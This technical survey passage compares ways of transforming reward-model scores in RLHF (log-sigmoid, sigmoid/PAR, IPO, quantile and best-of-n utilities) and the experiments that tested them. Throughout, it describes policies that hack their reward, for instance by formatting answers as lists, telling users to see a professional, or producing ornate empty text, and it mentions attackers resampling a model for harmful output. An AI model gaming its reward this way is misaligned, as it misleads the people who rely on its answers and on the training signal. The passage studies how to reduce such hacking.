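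At equal KL, the raw policy necessarily has the higher average reward, 2.7 against 2.0. The log-sigmoid policy is designed to produce responses that a judge would approve, and it has the higher approval rate, 81% against 76%. That gain is modest if all four rewards are right. But if the reward model has badly overrated D, which is really no better than A, the approval rate falls to 70% for the log-sigmoid policy and to 40% for the raw one. Most of the benefit in this example is protection against errors at the top of the reward scale.

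### Experiments with a single reward

Wang and colleagues tested the transformation on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Each example is a conversation between a person and an assistant, with two candidates for the assistant's last reply and a label for the preferred one. The helpfulness set has 44,000 examples and the harmlessness set has 42,000. They used half of each set to train a reward model, a T5-base network with 220 million parameters, and the other half for RLHF.

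The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred replies from the helpfulness data and used the result as the base policy in every run. They then trained with PPO for 20,000 steps for each combination of utility and KL coefficient, using eight coefficients for helpfulness and six for harmlessness. As described earlier, the references were the base policy's estimated 85th percentile for helpfulness and canned refusals for harmlessness.

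Two automated evaluators scored the results:

- A larger reward model, T5-XXL, learned from the same preference data. A response won on helpfulness if it scored above the 85th percentile of base responses, and on harmlessness if it scored above the 95th.
- A medium-sized PaLM-2 model, prompted without further training, compared each response with one from the base policy. It saw each pair in both orders and gave eight verdicts per order, and the majority decided.

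The transformed reward had the higher win rate under both evaluators, on both tasks and at every KL distance.

The T5-XXL result is the weaker evidence. For helpfulness, a response won if it scored above the same percentile that training had used as its reference, so the win rate closely resembles what the log-sigmoid was designed to improve. Wang and colleagues report that other percentiles gave consistent results. The evaluator could also share the training reward model's mistakes, since both were trained on the same data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found signs of this problem with much the same models and helpfulness data. Their prompted PaLM-2 judge detected more reward hacking than their T5-XXL evaluator did, and the win rates from the PaLM-2 judge fell as KL grew.

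The prompted judge's agreement is therefore stronger evidence. But both evaluators counted wins regardless of margin, which favors a utility that flattens above the reference. Whether that is a flaw depends again on whether the goal is a response that is "good enough".

To see where the gains came from, Wang and colleagues took pairs of policies with approximately matched KL and plotted histograms of their responses' rewards, as scored by the reward model used in training. The transformed policy had fewer very low and very high rewards. They interpreted the drop in low rewards as less underfitting (fewer prompts on which training achieved little) and the drop in high rewards as less reward hacking. In the four-response example, the transformed policy likewise puts less probability on both A and D at matched KL. The histograms confirm that PPO moved the policy in the direction the formula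 predicts, but on their own they can't show that the high-reward responses it avoided were bad.

Wang and colleagues also checked this more directly by grouping responses by their reward under the training model and comparing the groups' T5-XXL scores. The transformed policy showed less overoptimisation, where a response's training reward exceeds its T5-XXL score, most clearly among the responses with the highest rewards.

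Wang and colleagues also counted two shortcuts, formats that the reward model favours whether or not they improve the answer. One is writing the answer as a list. Eisenstein and colleagues found that about 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but that the share rose to roughly half for several of the policies they trained. The other is telling the user to consult a professional. Wang and colleagues found it by running a topic model on the output of a harmlessness policy trained on the raw reward, at a KL of about 14, and then searched for words such as "therapist", "doctor" and "lawyer". Policies trained on the raw reward used both shortcuts heavily, and policies trained on the transformed reward used them much less.

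This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on a second reward model. But the search for the harmlessness shortcut covered only the raw policy's habits, so it would have missed any habit peculiar to the transformed policy. Recommending a doctor is also sometimes the right answer, which a word count can't take into account.

All of these results come from one small policy model and one family of datasets. Fu and colleagues later compared the LSC transformation with several alternatives, which the next section covers.

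### When the probabilities are wrong

Theorem 1 assumes that $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ is the real probability that a judge would prefer the response. For this to hold, the reward model must be calibrated, which correct ranking alone does not guarantee. If a model is calibrated, then across all the pairs where it predicts a 90% chance that one response will be preferred, that response is preferred 90% of the time.

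*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found very few earlier studies of this property. In its experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, adding errors to the training labels reduced the calibration error. One plausible explanation is that the model trained on clean labels was overconfident and the added errors pulled its probabilities back towards 50%.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which a model must pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, where a small slip can ruin a response. The paper leaves the effect of miscalibration on fine-tuning to future work.

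Suppose a reward model is overconfident by a factor of two, so that the true rewards in the example are −1, 0, 1 and 3. For the raw reward this error is harmless, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, and a developer who tunes $\beta$ to a given KL ends up with the same policy. With the log-sigmoid, the error changes the policy even when the KL is held fixed. At the same KL of 1.52 nats, the corrected rewards give D 23% instead of 12%, and C 52% instead of 65%. An overconfident reward model makes the utility flatten too early, so the policy stops favoring the better of two responses that judges could still tell apart.

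Developers could correct the error by fitting a single scale factor to held-out comparisons before applying the log-sigmoid, if the error is the same for all responses. But training moves the policy towards responses unlike those the annotators compared. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 T5-base reward models on the helpfulness data, and each agreed with about two thirds of the held-out labels. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave the top score to different responses more than half the time. In their summarisation experiments, RLHF made the disagreements worse. So a reward model that is well calibrated on ordinary pairs may be poorly calibrated on the responses that RLHF produces.

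### When the tilt is strong

The log-sigmoid never becomes completely flat, so a small enough $\beta$ still concentrates the target on the highest-scoring response. The transformation only lowers the $\beta$ at which this happens. In the example, D overtakes C as the most probable response when $1/\beta$ reaches about 18. At $1/\beta = 49$, the strongest setting that Wang and colleagues used for helpfulness, the target gives D 98% of the probability. A toy example with four responses is weak evidence of where the highest scorer would take over for a real model.

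Wang and colleagues needed smaller KL coefficients with the transformed reward to reach the same KL. For helpfulness, $1/\beta$ ranged from 3.5 to 11 with the raw reward and from 7 to 49 with the transformed one. Even so, the transformed reward kept the gaps near the top small. For the two responses that beat the reference with probability 0.99 and 0.999, its multiplier is between 1.07 and 1.6 across these settings, while the raw reward's is at least 3,000.

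The upper limit on the utility also holds at any $\beta$. If an error in the reward model gave some response a reward of 60 instead of 6, the raw tilt would favour it over D by an enormous factor. Under the log-sigmoid with $1/\beta = 49$, its odds against D would improve by only 13%.

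## Probability, log-probability or log-odds of winning

The log-sigmoid is one of three simple utilities that developers can build from a Bradley-Terry reward model and a reference response. Let $p$ be the probability that a response beats the reference. The raw reward, measured from the reference, is the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the log-sigmoid is $\log p$. The third utility is the probability itself, which is the sigmoid of the centred reward:

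$$u(x,y) = p = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The probability, log-probability and log-odds of winning all rank the responses to a prompt in the same order. The table gives the odds multiplier at $\beta = 1$ when one response has a higher win probability than another.

| Win probabilities compared | Log-odds (raw reward) | log p (log-sigmoid) | p (sigmoid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.1 | 11 | 10 | 1.09 |
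| 0.1 and 0.5 | 9 | 5 | 1.49 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.49 |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 11 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.99 and 0.999 | 10 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 and 0.999 | 99,000 | 100 | 2.7 |

The log-odds give every step in the table about equal weight. $\log p$ behaves like the log-odds among bad responses and flattens out among good ones. The sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so it mostly separates responses with a real chance of winning from those with a real chance of losing.

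Because $p$ lies between 0 and 1, the sigmoid's multiplier cannot exceed $e^{1/\beta}$. $\log p$ has an upper bound but no lower bound. With $\beta = 1$, it cuts the odds of a response that wins one comparison in a million by a factor of 500,000 relative to one that wins half the time.

The sigmoid also weakens the tilt. Its slope, $p(1-p)$, is at most a quarter, so two sigmoid values differ by at most a quarter of the difference in rewards, as *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) proves. A sigmoid multiplier is therefore never larger than the one the raw reward would give with $\beta$ four times as large. In the four-response example at $\beta = 1$, the sigmoid policy is 0.04 nats from the base, compared with 0.31 for the log-sigmoid and 3.37 for the raw reward.

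### One objective with a choice of function

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, put the choice into a single objective. Draw a response $y$ from the policy in training and an opponent $y'$ from some fixed distribution $\mu$, then apply a non-decreasing function $\Psi$ to the probability that $y$ wins:

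$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \text{ beats } y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

This objective is ordinary KL-regularised training with the utility $u(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}[\Psi(P(y \text{ beats } y'))]$, so the optimum is a tilted policy. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, $u(y)$ is $r(y)$ minus the opponents' average reward. That average is the same for every $y$, so the target policy is the same as in standard RLHF and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). If $\Psi$ is the identity, $u(y)$ is the average chance of winning, and the resulting method is called identity preference optimisation (IPO). The log-sigmoid is the case where $\Psi = \log$ and $\mu$ always returns the same reference response.

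The tilted policy has the highest average utility of any policy at its KL distance from the base, so each choice of $\Psi$ optimises a different utility.

| Ψ | Highest at a given KL | Methods with this target |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | Average raw reward | RLHF on the raw reward, DPO |
| Logarithm | Average log-probability of winning | Log-sigmoid |
| Identity | Win rate | IPO, sigmoid of the centred reward |

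*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) treats all of these as versions of win rate. It proves that under the Bradley-Terry model, every strictly increasing $\Psi$ has the same optimum without a KL penalty. This matches the earlier point that the transformation stops mattering as $\beta$ approaches 0.

If the Bradley-Terry model fails, the choice of $\Psi$ can even change how responses rank. In an example adapted from one by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, response A beats one rival 99.9% of the time but beats two others only 25% of the time, while response B beats each of its three rivals 75% of the time. If each response is also counted as tying with itself, A has the higher average log-odds (1.18 against 0.82), but B has the higher average win probability (0.69 against 0.50). A leads in average log-odds only because of its 99.9% matchup, which barely changes its average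 win probability.

### The argument for a bounded utility

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prefer the identity because it is bounded. Suppose annotators always choose $y$ over $y'$. The Bradley-Terry rewards that fit this best are infinitely far apart, so the optimal policy never produces $y'$, however large the KL penalty's coefficient $\beta$ is. This is common in small datasets. If annotators prefer the better response 80% of the time and three of them compare the pair, all three choose it about half the time, and the preference then looks certain.

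With the identity transform, $\beta$ still controls the optimal policy when one response always wins. If two responses have equal base probability and the first always beats the second, their average win probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, because each response ties with itself. The optimal policy then gives the first response a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, which is 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

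Wang and colleagues describe their transformation as partly a way to bring this insight about bounded utilities into the usual pipeline, but it bounds the utility only from above. If a response never wins, $\log p$ is minus infinity, and the log-sigmoid target excludes the response at every $\beta$, just as the log-odds target does. In practice, a trained reward model underfits such preferences and gives finite scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this underfitting protects standard RLHF, and that DPO loses the protection because it has no separate reward model.

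IPO needs no reward model either. Its loss takes each annotated pair of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ and pulls the log of their odds multiplier towards a fixed number:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ this aims at a multiplier of $e^5 \approx 148$ for every pair. A bounded multiplier cannot always reverse the base policy's ranking, a limit that *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes precise. If the base policy favours the loser by more than 148 to 1, a policy with zero loss on that pair still favours the loser. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that the loss controls only ratios. The probabilities of both responses could fall together, shifting probability to responses that nobody has compared.

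The same choice of function arises when training a model against a classifier. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares four ways to turn a classifier's probability into a reward, including the log-odds and the probability itself, which is the only bounded reward of the four.

### The three targets at equal KL

Much of the difference in the first table is in strength, which a smaller $\beta$ can undo. Setting $\beta$ so that each policy is 1.52 nats from the base removes that part and leaves the difference in shape.

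| Response | Base | Log-odds, β ≈ 1.5 | log p, β = 0.25 | p, β ≈ 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Win rate against the reference | 31% | 76% | 80.8% | 81.3% |
| Win rate if D is really no better than A | 30% | 40% | 70% | 68% |

The two transformed utilities give similar policies, and both are far from the policy given by the raw reward. The sigmoid policy necessarily has the highest win rate, but only by half a point. The two differ most visibly in how often they produce the lowest-reward response, A, which is about once in 700 responses for the log-sigmoid policy and once in 36 for the sigmoid policy. The sigmoid policy takes more probability away from B and gives a little more to D.

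If A is a dull answer, the two policies are about equally good, but if it is dangerous, a developer would want the log-sigmoid. The sigmoid is better if the reward model's low scores are unreliable, because a good response wrongly scored near the bottom loses less probability than it would under the log-sigmoid.

The transforms also differ in how strongly they affect the policy on hard prompts. When every response to a prompt has a win probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the sigmoid at $\beta = 0.15$ multiplies the odds of the best response against the worst by only 1.8, while the log-sigmoid at $\beta = 0.25$ multiplies them by 10,000. The sigmoid would therefore bring little improvement on prompts where the base policy nearly always fails.

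### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues tested the sigmoid under the name Preference as Reward (PAR). The utility is the sigmoid averaged over $M$ reference responses from the base policy:

$$u(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^m)\big)$$

PAR's reward estimates the chance that a response beats a random one from the base policy. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives that same chance as the reward behind IPO. So PAR has the same target as IPO, but uses a reward model and reinforcement learning instead of a loss on preference pairs.

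Fu and colleagues arrived at the function from the principles that the reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. They trained the small Gemma2-2B model with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The KL coefficient was 0.005 for every method. They then used a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare each policy with the base policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, with a correction for response length. DeepSeek-V3 also scored the policies out of 10 on MT-Bench.

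| Utility | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Raw reward, standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Raw reward, clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid (LSC) | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
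| Raw reward, rescaled to 0–1 by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Training with the raw reward failed completely. One resulting policy answered a request for slides about chip design in aerospace with ornate phrases that meant almost nothing. The log-sigmoid avoided most of the damage, but the policy ended slightly below the base policy on AlpacaEval, and its win rate fell during training while its reward kept rising. PAR had the best result on both benchmarks. During a second pass of training, PAR kept its win rate, while min-max rescaling lost some.

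This appears to be the only published experiment that directly compares the log-sigmoid and the sigmoid, and it covers one small model, one dataset and one algorithm.

### Other models and algorithms

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared PAR only with the raw reward. They used four base models (Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B-Base), Anthropic's helpfulness data and GPT-5-nano as judge. Besides PPO, they tried Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a simpler algorithm that also uses a critic, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. They also trained each model with DPO for comparison.

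Under PPO, the raw reward led to reward hacking on both Gemma models and on Llama. Its win rate fell to zero on Gemma2-9B and also collapsed on Llama, while PAR's stayed above 60%. On Qwen, neither win rate collapsed, and the two rewards did about equally well. Under A2C, the raw reward's win rate fell to 40% on Gemma2-2B, where PAR's held at about 74%, and to zero on Gemma2-9B. Llama and Qwen were stable under A2C with both rewards.

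Under GRPO the differences were smaller. Neither reward led to collapse on the Gemma models. On Llama the win rate with the raw reward fell from about 68% to 52%, while PAR finished near 62%. On Qwen the raw reward did slightly better than PAR, with 84% against 81%. DPO, which needs less compute than any of these methods, was often competitive, and on Llama its 74% win rate beat both GRPO runs.

Two of the researchers also judged 200 of the PPO comparisons between PAR and the base policy by hand. They preferred the trained policy 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. This supports the automated judge's reliability, though the sample contained no responses from policies trained on the raw reward.

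Fu and colleagues say that PAR has a limited effect on peak performance, measured by the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the win rate stays high for longer, so the exact point at which a developer stops training matters less.

### Did the target or the training make the difference?

Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's benefit to its effect on PPO's critic, which learns to predict the total reward by minimising a squared error. They argue that very large rewards make the critic's predictions erratic, which makes the policy's updates too aggressive, and that bounding the reward avoids this. Consistent with this explanation, the critic's loss was much steadier with PAR, and the benefit was largest for the two algorithms that have a critic.

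They support this with a theorem that bounds the variance of the accumulated reward by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. With the $\gamma = 0.999$ used in these runs, the bound is one million, which is too loose to explain anything about them. The reward's limited range explains more, since a single final reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. The steadier critic loss is also partly automatic, because dividing every reward by 10 divides a squared error by 100.

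Two cases in the table don't fit the critic explanation well. Standardised rewards are moderate in size and clipped rewards are bounded at any moment, yet both policies performed very badly. Clipping may have failed to help because its window moves upwards as the policy's average reward rises. A fixed ceiling of 5 on the raw reward did help.

A second explanation is that the successful utilities weakened the tilt. At any given moment, min-max rescaling shifts the rewards and divides them by their range, which has the same effect on the target policy as a larger $\beta$. If the rewards ranged over 20 points, rescaled training with a coefficient of 0.005 would aim at the same policy as raw training with 0.1. Fu and colleagues ran the raw reward with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1, and the larger one gave a lower reward and a better win rate. So raising $\beta$ on the raw reward would probably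 achieve a good part of what min-max rescaling does.

Results in the table roughly improve as the slope falls. The raw reward has a slope of 1, as does the clipped reward inside its window, and both failed. The log-sigmoid did better. Its slope is between 0.5 and 1 below its reference, and most of the early training took place there because the reference in this experiment was the 85th percentile of base responses. The sigmoid and min-max rescaling did best. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, and the slope of min-max rescaling is even lower if the rewards range over more than 4 points. Because all the methods shared one KL coefficient, the comparison mixes the effect of the utility's shape with the effect of the tilt's strength.

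Fu and colleagues' coefficient of 0.005 was also unfavourable to the log-sigmoid. Wang and colleagues used no coefficient below about 0.02 in the single-reward experiments where the log-sigmoid did well. In Wang and colleagues' interpretation, a coefficient of 0.005 amounts to requiring approval from 200 judges.

The sigmoid's shape probably has some effect too. At a coefficient of 0.005, the sigmoid caps the odds multiplier at $e^{200}$, which is too high to constrain the policy, but its flattening still discourages drift from the reference policy. Once a policy wins 95% of its comparisons, it can gain at most 0.05 more utility, enough to offset only 10 nats of KL. With raw reward, each additional point offsets 200 nats, however well the policy already does. This would explain why PAR lasted through a second pass and min-max rescaling didn't.

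Flattening at high rewards can't explain why PAR beat the log-sigmoid, because $\log p$ and $p$ have almost the same slope when $p$ is close to 1. The remaining possible explanations are the log-sigmoid's higher reference, which delays the flattening, its steep slope when $p$ is small, and its unbounded negative rewards, which could still disturb a critic. The experiment changed the function and the reference together, so it can't separate their effects.

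GRPO has no critic, but it is only a limited test of the critic explanation. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, five in these experiments, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division cancels any change of scale, so if the sigmoid is nearly straight across the group, PAR and the raw reward give nearly identical updates. We would therefore expect a smaller effect under GRPO on either explanation. After the division, PAR differs from the raw reward mostly in shape, and this difference added 10 points on Llama and lost 3 on Qwen. The Llama run with the raw reward also shows that reward hacking can happen without a critic.

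A flat utility can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the gradient is close to zero when the rewards of a policy's own responses vary little. Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often, with win probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient on their log-odds is a quarter of the difference in utility. That gradient is 0.58 with $\log p$ and 0.02 with the sigmoid. A policy that learns more slowly has hacked the reward less by the end of a fixed run, whatever its target. PPO as Fu and colleagues implemented it rescales the updates within each batch, which offsets some of this, but prompts with flat utilities still affect the updates less than the others do.

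PAR changes the optimal policy, so it does not fit the account of reward shaping in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey that describes shaping as a way to speed up or guide learning without substantially changing that policy. Other methods change only the training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) leave the reward as it is and penalise large gradients, and they still report less hacking and higher win rates. Zhang and Ranganath found that the success of the optimisation predicted a model's performance better than choices that change the ideal solution, so differences between training runs can easily hide differences between targets.

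### What a fair comparison would need

A test of the utility's shape would use the same reward model, base policy and reference for every utility. It would train policies with each utility, using several random seeds and a range of KL coefficients wide enough for the policies to cover the same KL distances, and compare them at equal KL. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses this design to compare two algorithms, plotting reward against KL as the coefficient varies, and most of the differences it finds look like noise. A comparison of utilities would need a measure other than the training reward, because the raw tilt wins on that measure by construction. A plain win rate against the base policy is similarly biased towards the sigmoid, so the test should also count very bad responses.

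The comparison must include the raw reward with a large $\beta$. If it matches PAR at equal KL, the sigmoid's advantage in the existing results came from how strongly it weights the reward against the KL penalty. Running both the log-sigmoid and the sigmoid with each reference (the median and the 85th percentile) would show how much of the gap between them comes from the function rather than the reference.

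The effect on the target can also be measured without training. A developer could reweight a large pool of base responses by each exponentiated utility, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* does, and have an independent judge score the result. Any further difference between trained policies would come from training. However, reweighting a pool of 8,192 responses can't move a policy more than $\log 8192 \approx 9$ nats from the base, and the policy in which Wang and colleagues found the habit of recommending professionals was about 14 nats away.

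## Transformations based on rank among the base model's responses

The log-sigmoid and the sigmoid both need a well-chosen reference reward, and with both, the target policy changes if the reward model is overconfident. A rank-based utility avoids these problems because it depends only on where a response's reward ranks among those of the base policy's responses to the same prompt.

### The quantile reward

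The quantile reward of a response is the share of base-policy responses to the same prompt that score no higher:

$$q(x,y) = P_{y'\sim\pi_0}\big(r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big)$$

In the four-response example, the quantile reward $q$ is 0.60 for A, 0.90 for B, 0.99 for C and 1 for D. If the higher score always wins a comparison, $q$ equals the average chance of beating a response from the base model, which is the utility IPO uses.

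Applying a strictly increasing function to the reward preserves every comparison between responses, so it leaves $q$ unchanged. Adding a different constant on each prompt doesn't change $q$ either, nor does doubling every reward, as the overconfidence discussed earlier did.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* argues that preference judgments identify a reward only up to an increasing transformation, so the average reward has no fixed meaning but the win rate does. This is a reason to use ranks, and the argument holds if annotators always choose the better response. If their choices are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, the comparisons also carry information about the size of the gaps between rewards, which ranking discards.

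When rewards are continuous, so that ties never happen, $q$ is uniformly distributed on $[0,1]$ under the base policy. For example, 30% of base responses fall in the bottom 30% by definition. The distribution is the same for every prompt, base policy and reward model.

### Comparing utilities on one interval

Let the utility be any function $\Phi(q)$. Because $q$ is uniform under the base policy, the tilted policy has this density over quantiles:

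$$f(q) = \frac{e^{\Phi(q)/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{\Phi(t)/\beta}\,dt}$$

The value $f(q)$ is the factor by which the tilt multiplies the probability of a response at quantile $q$. The win rate over the base policy is $\int_0^1 q f(q)\,dq$, and the KL distance is $\int_0^1 f(q)\log f(q)\,dq$. Both depend only on $\Phi$ and $\beta$, so *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses them to compare transformations before training anything. A response wins here if the reward model scores it higher, so these win rates don't show whether people would agree.

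| Utility | Density at quantile q | Win rate over base | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, with β = 1/8 | exp(8q) / 372 | 0.875 | 1.08 |
| log q, with β = 1/7 | 8q⁷ | 0.889 | 1.20 |
| Hard threshold, top 15% | 6.7 above 0.85, otherwise 0 | 0.925 | 1.90 |

The threshold has the highest win rate only because its policy moves furthest from the base model. At the same KL of 1.90 nats, the policy for the identity utility $\Phi(q) = q$ would win 94.5% of the time. That policy, which is IPO's target, has the highest win rate possible at its KL.

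### Best-of-n as a tilt

The best of $n$ draws falls below quantile $q$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $q^n$. Differentiating gives the density $n q^{n-1}$. This is the tilted policy for $\Phi(q) = \log q$ with $\beta = 1/(n-1)$, so the second row of the table is exactly best-of-8. Methods that train a model to imitate best-of-$n$, such as BOND, therefore have the log-quantile as their utility.

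The log-quantile tilt resembles the log-sigmoid one. With $\beta = 1/7$, the log-sigmoid tilt conditions on seven judges each preferring the response to one fixed reference, while the log-quantile tilt conditions on the response outscoring seven separate draws from the base policy.

Best-of-n has a win rate of $n/(n+1)$ and a KL distance of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* compares these values with the identity's and finds that the gap in win rate is largest at $n = 2$, where it is less than one percentage point. At $n = 8$ it is less than a tenth of a point.

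These formulas assume that each response is unlikely under the base policy. The four-response example violates this assumption because the base policy gives A 60% of the time, so best-of-8 is 1.07 nats from the base policy instead of the 1.20 given by the formula.

### Hard thresholds and quantilizers

A hard threshold gives every response above some quantile the same utility and rules out the rest. The tilted policy is then the base policy conditioned on the response passing the threshold. One way to sample from it is to draw responses from the base policy until one passes, which takes 6.7 draws on average when the threshold keeps the top 15%. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) calls this procedure rewind-and-repeat and finds, in the examples it works through, that best-of-n has a higher win rate at the same KL divergence.

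However, win rates don't capture one argument for thresholds. Jessica Taylor proposed the same rule for AI agents in general, under the name quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI, the research institute where she worked, explained when announcing the paper that an agent that maximises a utility function can find unintended solutions if the function leaves out something its operators care about. For example, an agent told only to win money on the stock market might cause a crash. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the top fraction of some base distribution.

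With a threshold at the top 15%, no response can become more than $1/0.15 \approx 6.7$ times as common as under the base policy. If one base response in 10,000 has a flaw to which the reward model wrongly gives a high score, at most one in 1,500 of the new policy's responses will have it. By contrast, the raw reward at $\beta = 1$ made D 79 times as common in the four-response example.

Best-of-8 also has a cap, which is 8, but a threshold has the lowest possible cap for its KL distance. KL is the average of $\log f$ under the new policy, so it can't exceed the logarithm of the largest value of $f$, and the two are equal only if $f$ is constant wherever it isn't zero. Best-of-8 and a threshold that keeps the top 30% both have a KL distance of 1.20 nats, but the threshold's cap is 3.3.

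However, the protection is relative to the base policy, so a flaw that the base policy shows often can stay common. A severe flaw may be unacceptable even at a rate of one in 1,500. Keeping a smaller top fraction raises the average reward but also raises the cap.

### The best utility depends on how developers use the responses

The win rate discussed so far compares single responses. Developers may instead sample several responses and show the user only the best one. An attacker can also resample a model until it produces something harmful, in which case the worst response matters.

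Balashankar and colleagues prove that, for any such selection procedure, some transformation of the reward makes the best policy the target of ordinary KL-regularised training. This result is nearly trivial on its own, because any policy $\pi$ on the base policy's responses is the tilted policy for the utility $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. Their next theorem is more useful because it shows that the right utility for a response is the rate at which the win rate *after selection* rises as the policy gives that response more probability.

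With no selection, that rate is $q$ itself. When both the trained policy and the base policy return the best of $N$ samples, it is

$$\Phi(q) = -N^2\int_q^1 F(v)^{N-1}\,v^{N-1}\,dv$$

where $F(v)$ is the share of the trained policy's responses below base quantile $v$. The slope of this curve at $q$ is $N^2\,[q\,F(q)]^{N-1}$. A slightly better response at quantile $q$ matters only if the policy's other $N-1$ samples are all worse and the base policy's best sample is close to $q$. For most low quantiles this almost never happens, so the curve is flat at the bottom and steep at the top. For the worst of $N$ samples it is steep at the bottom and flat at the top.

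Because $F$ depends on the policy and the policy depends on $\Phi$, Balashankar and colleagues solve the two equations in turn until the solutions stop changing. They also found simple functions that do almost as well: $e^{10q}$ for the best of 4 samples and $-e^{-10q}$ for the worst of 4. The next table applies their formulas with every policy 1.20 nats from the base.

| Utility | Win rate, single response | Win rate, best of 4 | Win rate, worst of 4 | Largest increase in a response's probability |
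|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 89.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% | 9.1 times |
| log q (best-of-8) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 99.3% | 8.0 times |
| Hard threshold, top 30% | 85.0% | 79.3% | 99.6% | 3.3 times |
| exp(10q) | 83.0% | 94.8% | 80.5% | 25 times |
| −exp(−10q) | 87.9% | 84.8% | 99.7% | 5.0 times |

Under the utility $e^{10q}$, half of the policy's responses would rank in the base policy's top 4%, but one in seven would still fall below the base median. If someone samples four responses and keeps the best, it has a 94% chance of being in that top 4%, so the bad responses rarely matter. They matter if a user sees only one response, or if an attacker picks the worst.

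If a prompt's base rewards are Gaussian, tilting by the raw reward at 1.20 nats gives a win rate of 86% for single responses and about 94% for both the best and the worst of 4. For best-of-4, $e^{10q}$ is therefore barely better than the raw reward here, although it is five points better than $q$.

Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM-2 S with PPO. To estimate $q$, they drew 100 responses per training prompt from the base model, which took about 29% of total training time. The baselines were PPO on the raw reward, IPO and two methods that imitate best-of-n. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model, which agreed with about 77% of human preferences.

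- For the best of 4 samples, $e^{10q}$ had a win rate up to 3% higher than the best baseline on Anthropic's helpfulness data and up to 8% higher on summaries of Reddit posts.
- For the worst of 4 samples, the negative exponential was up to 5% better on harmlessness.
- For single responses, the identity did better than the baselines on helpfulness and harmlessness and about as well on summaries.

These are the largest gaps along each curve of win rate against KL. Some of the baselines also used a different training algorithm, so the transformation may not explain the whole difference. Still, $e^{5q}$ did better than $e^{10q}$ for the best of 2 samples, as the formulas predict. Both also beat the baselines for the best of 32, so a developer needn't know the exact number of samples in advance.

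Balashankar and colleagues also claim that the quantile reward, which they call the calibrated reward, makes reward hacking less likely. They added a stock phrase to the preferred responses in the training data and tested the reward models on pairs where the worse response had the phrase. The calibrated models were more accurate. But an exact quantile reward can't change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, so this gain must come from how they trained or estimated the calibrated models.

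### A normaliser known in advance

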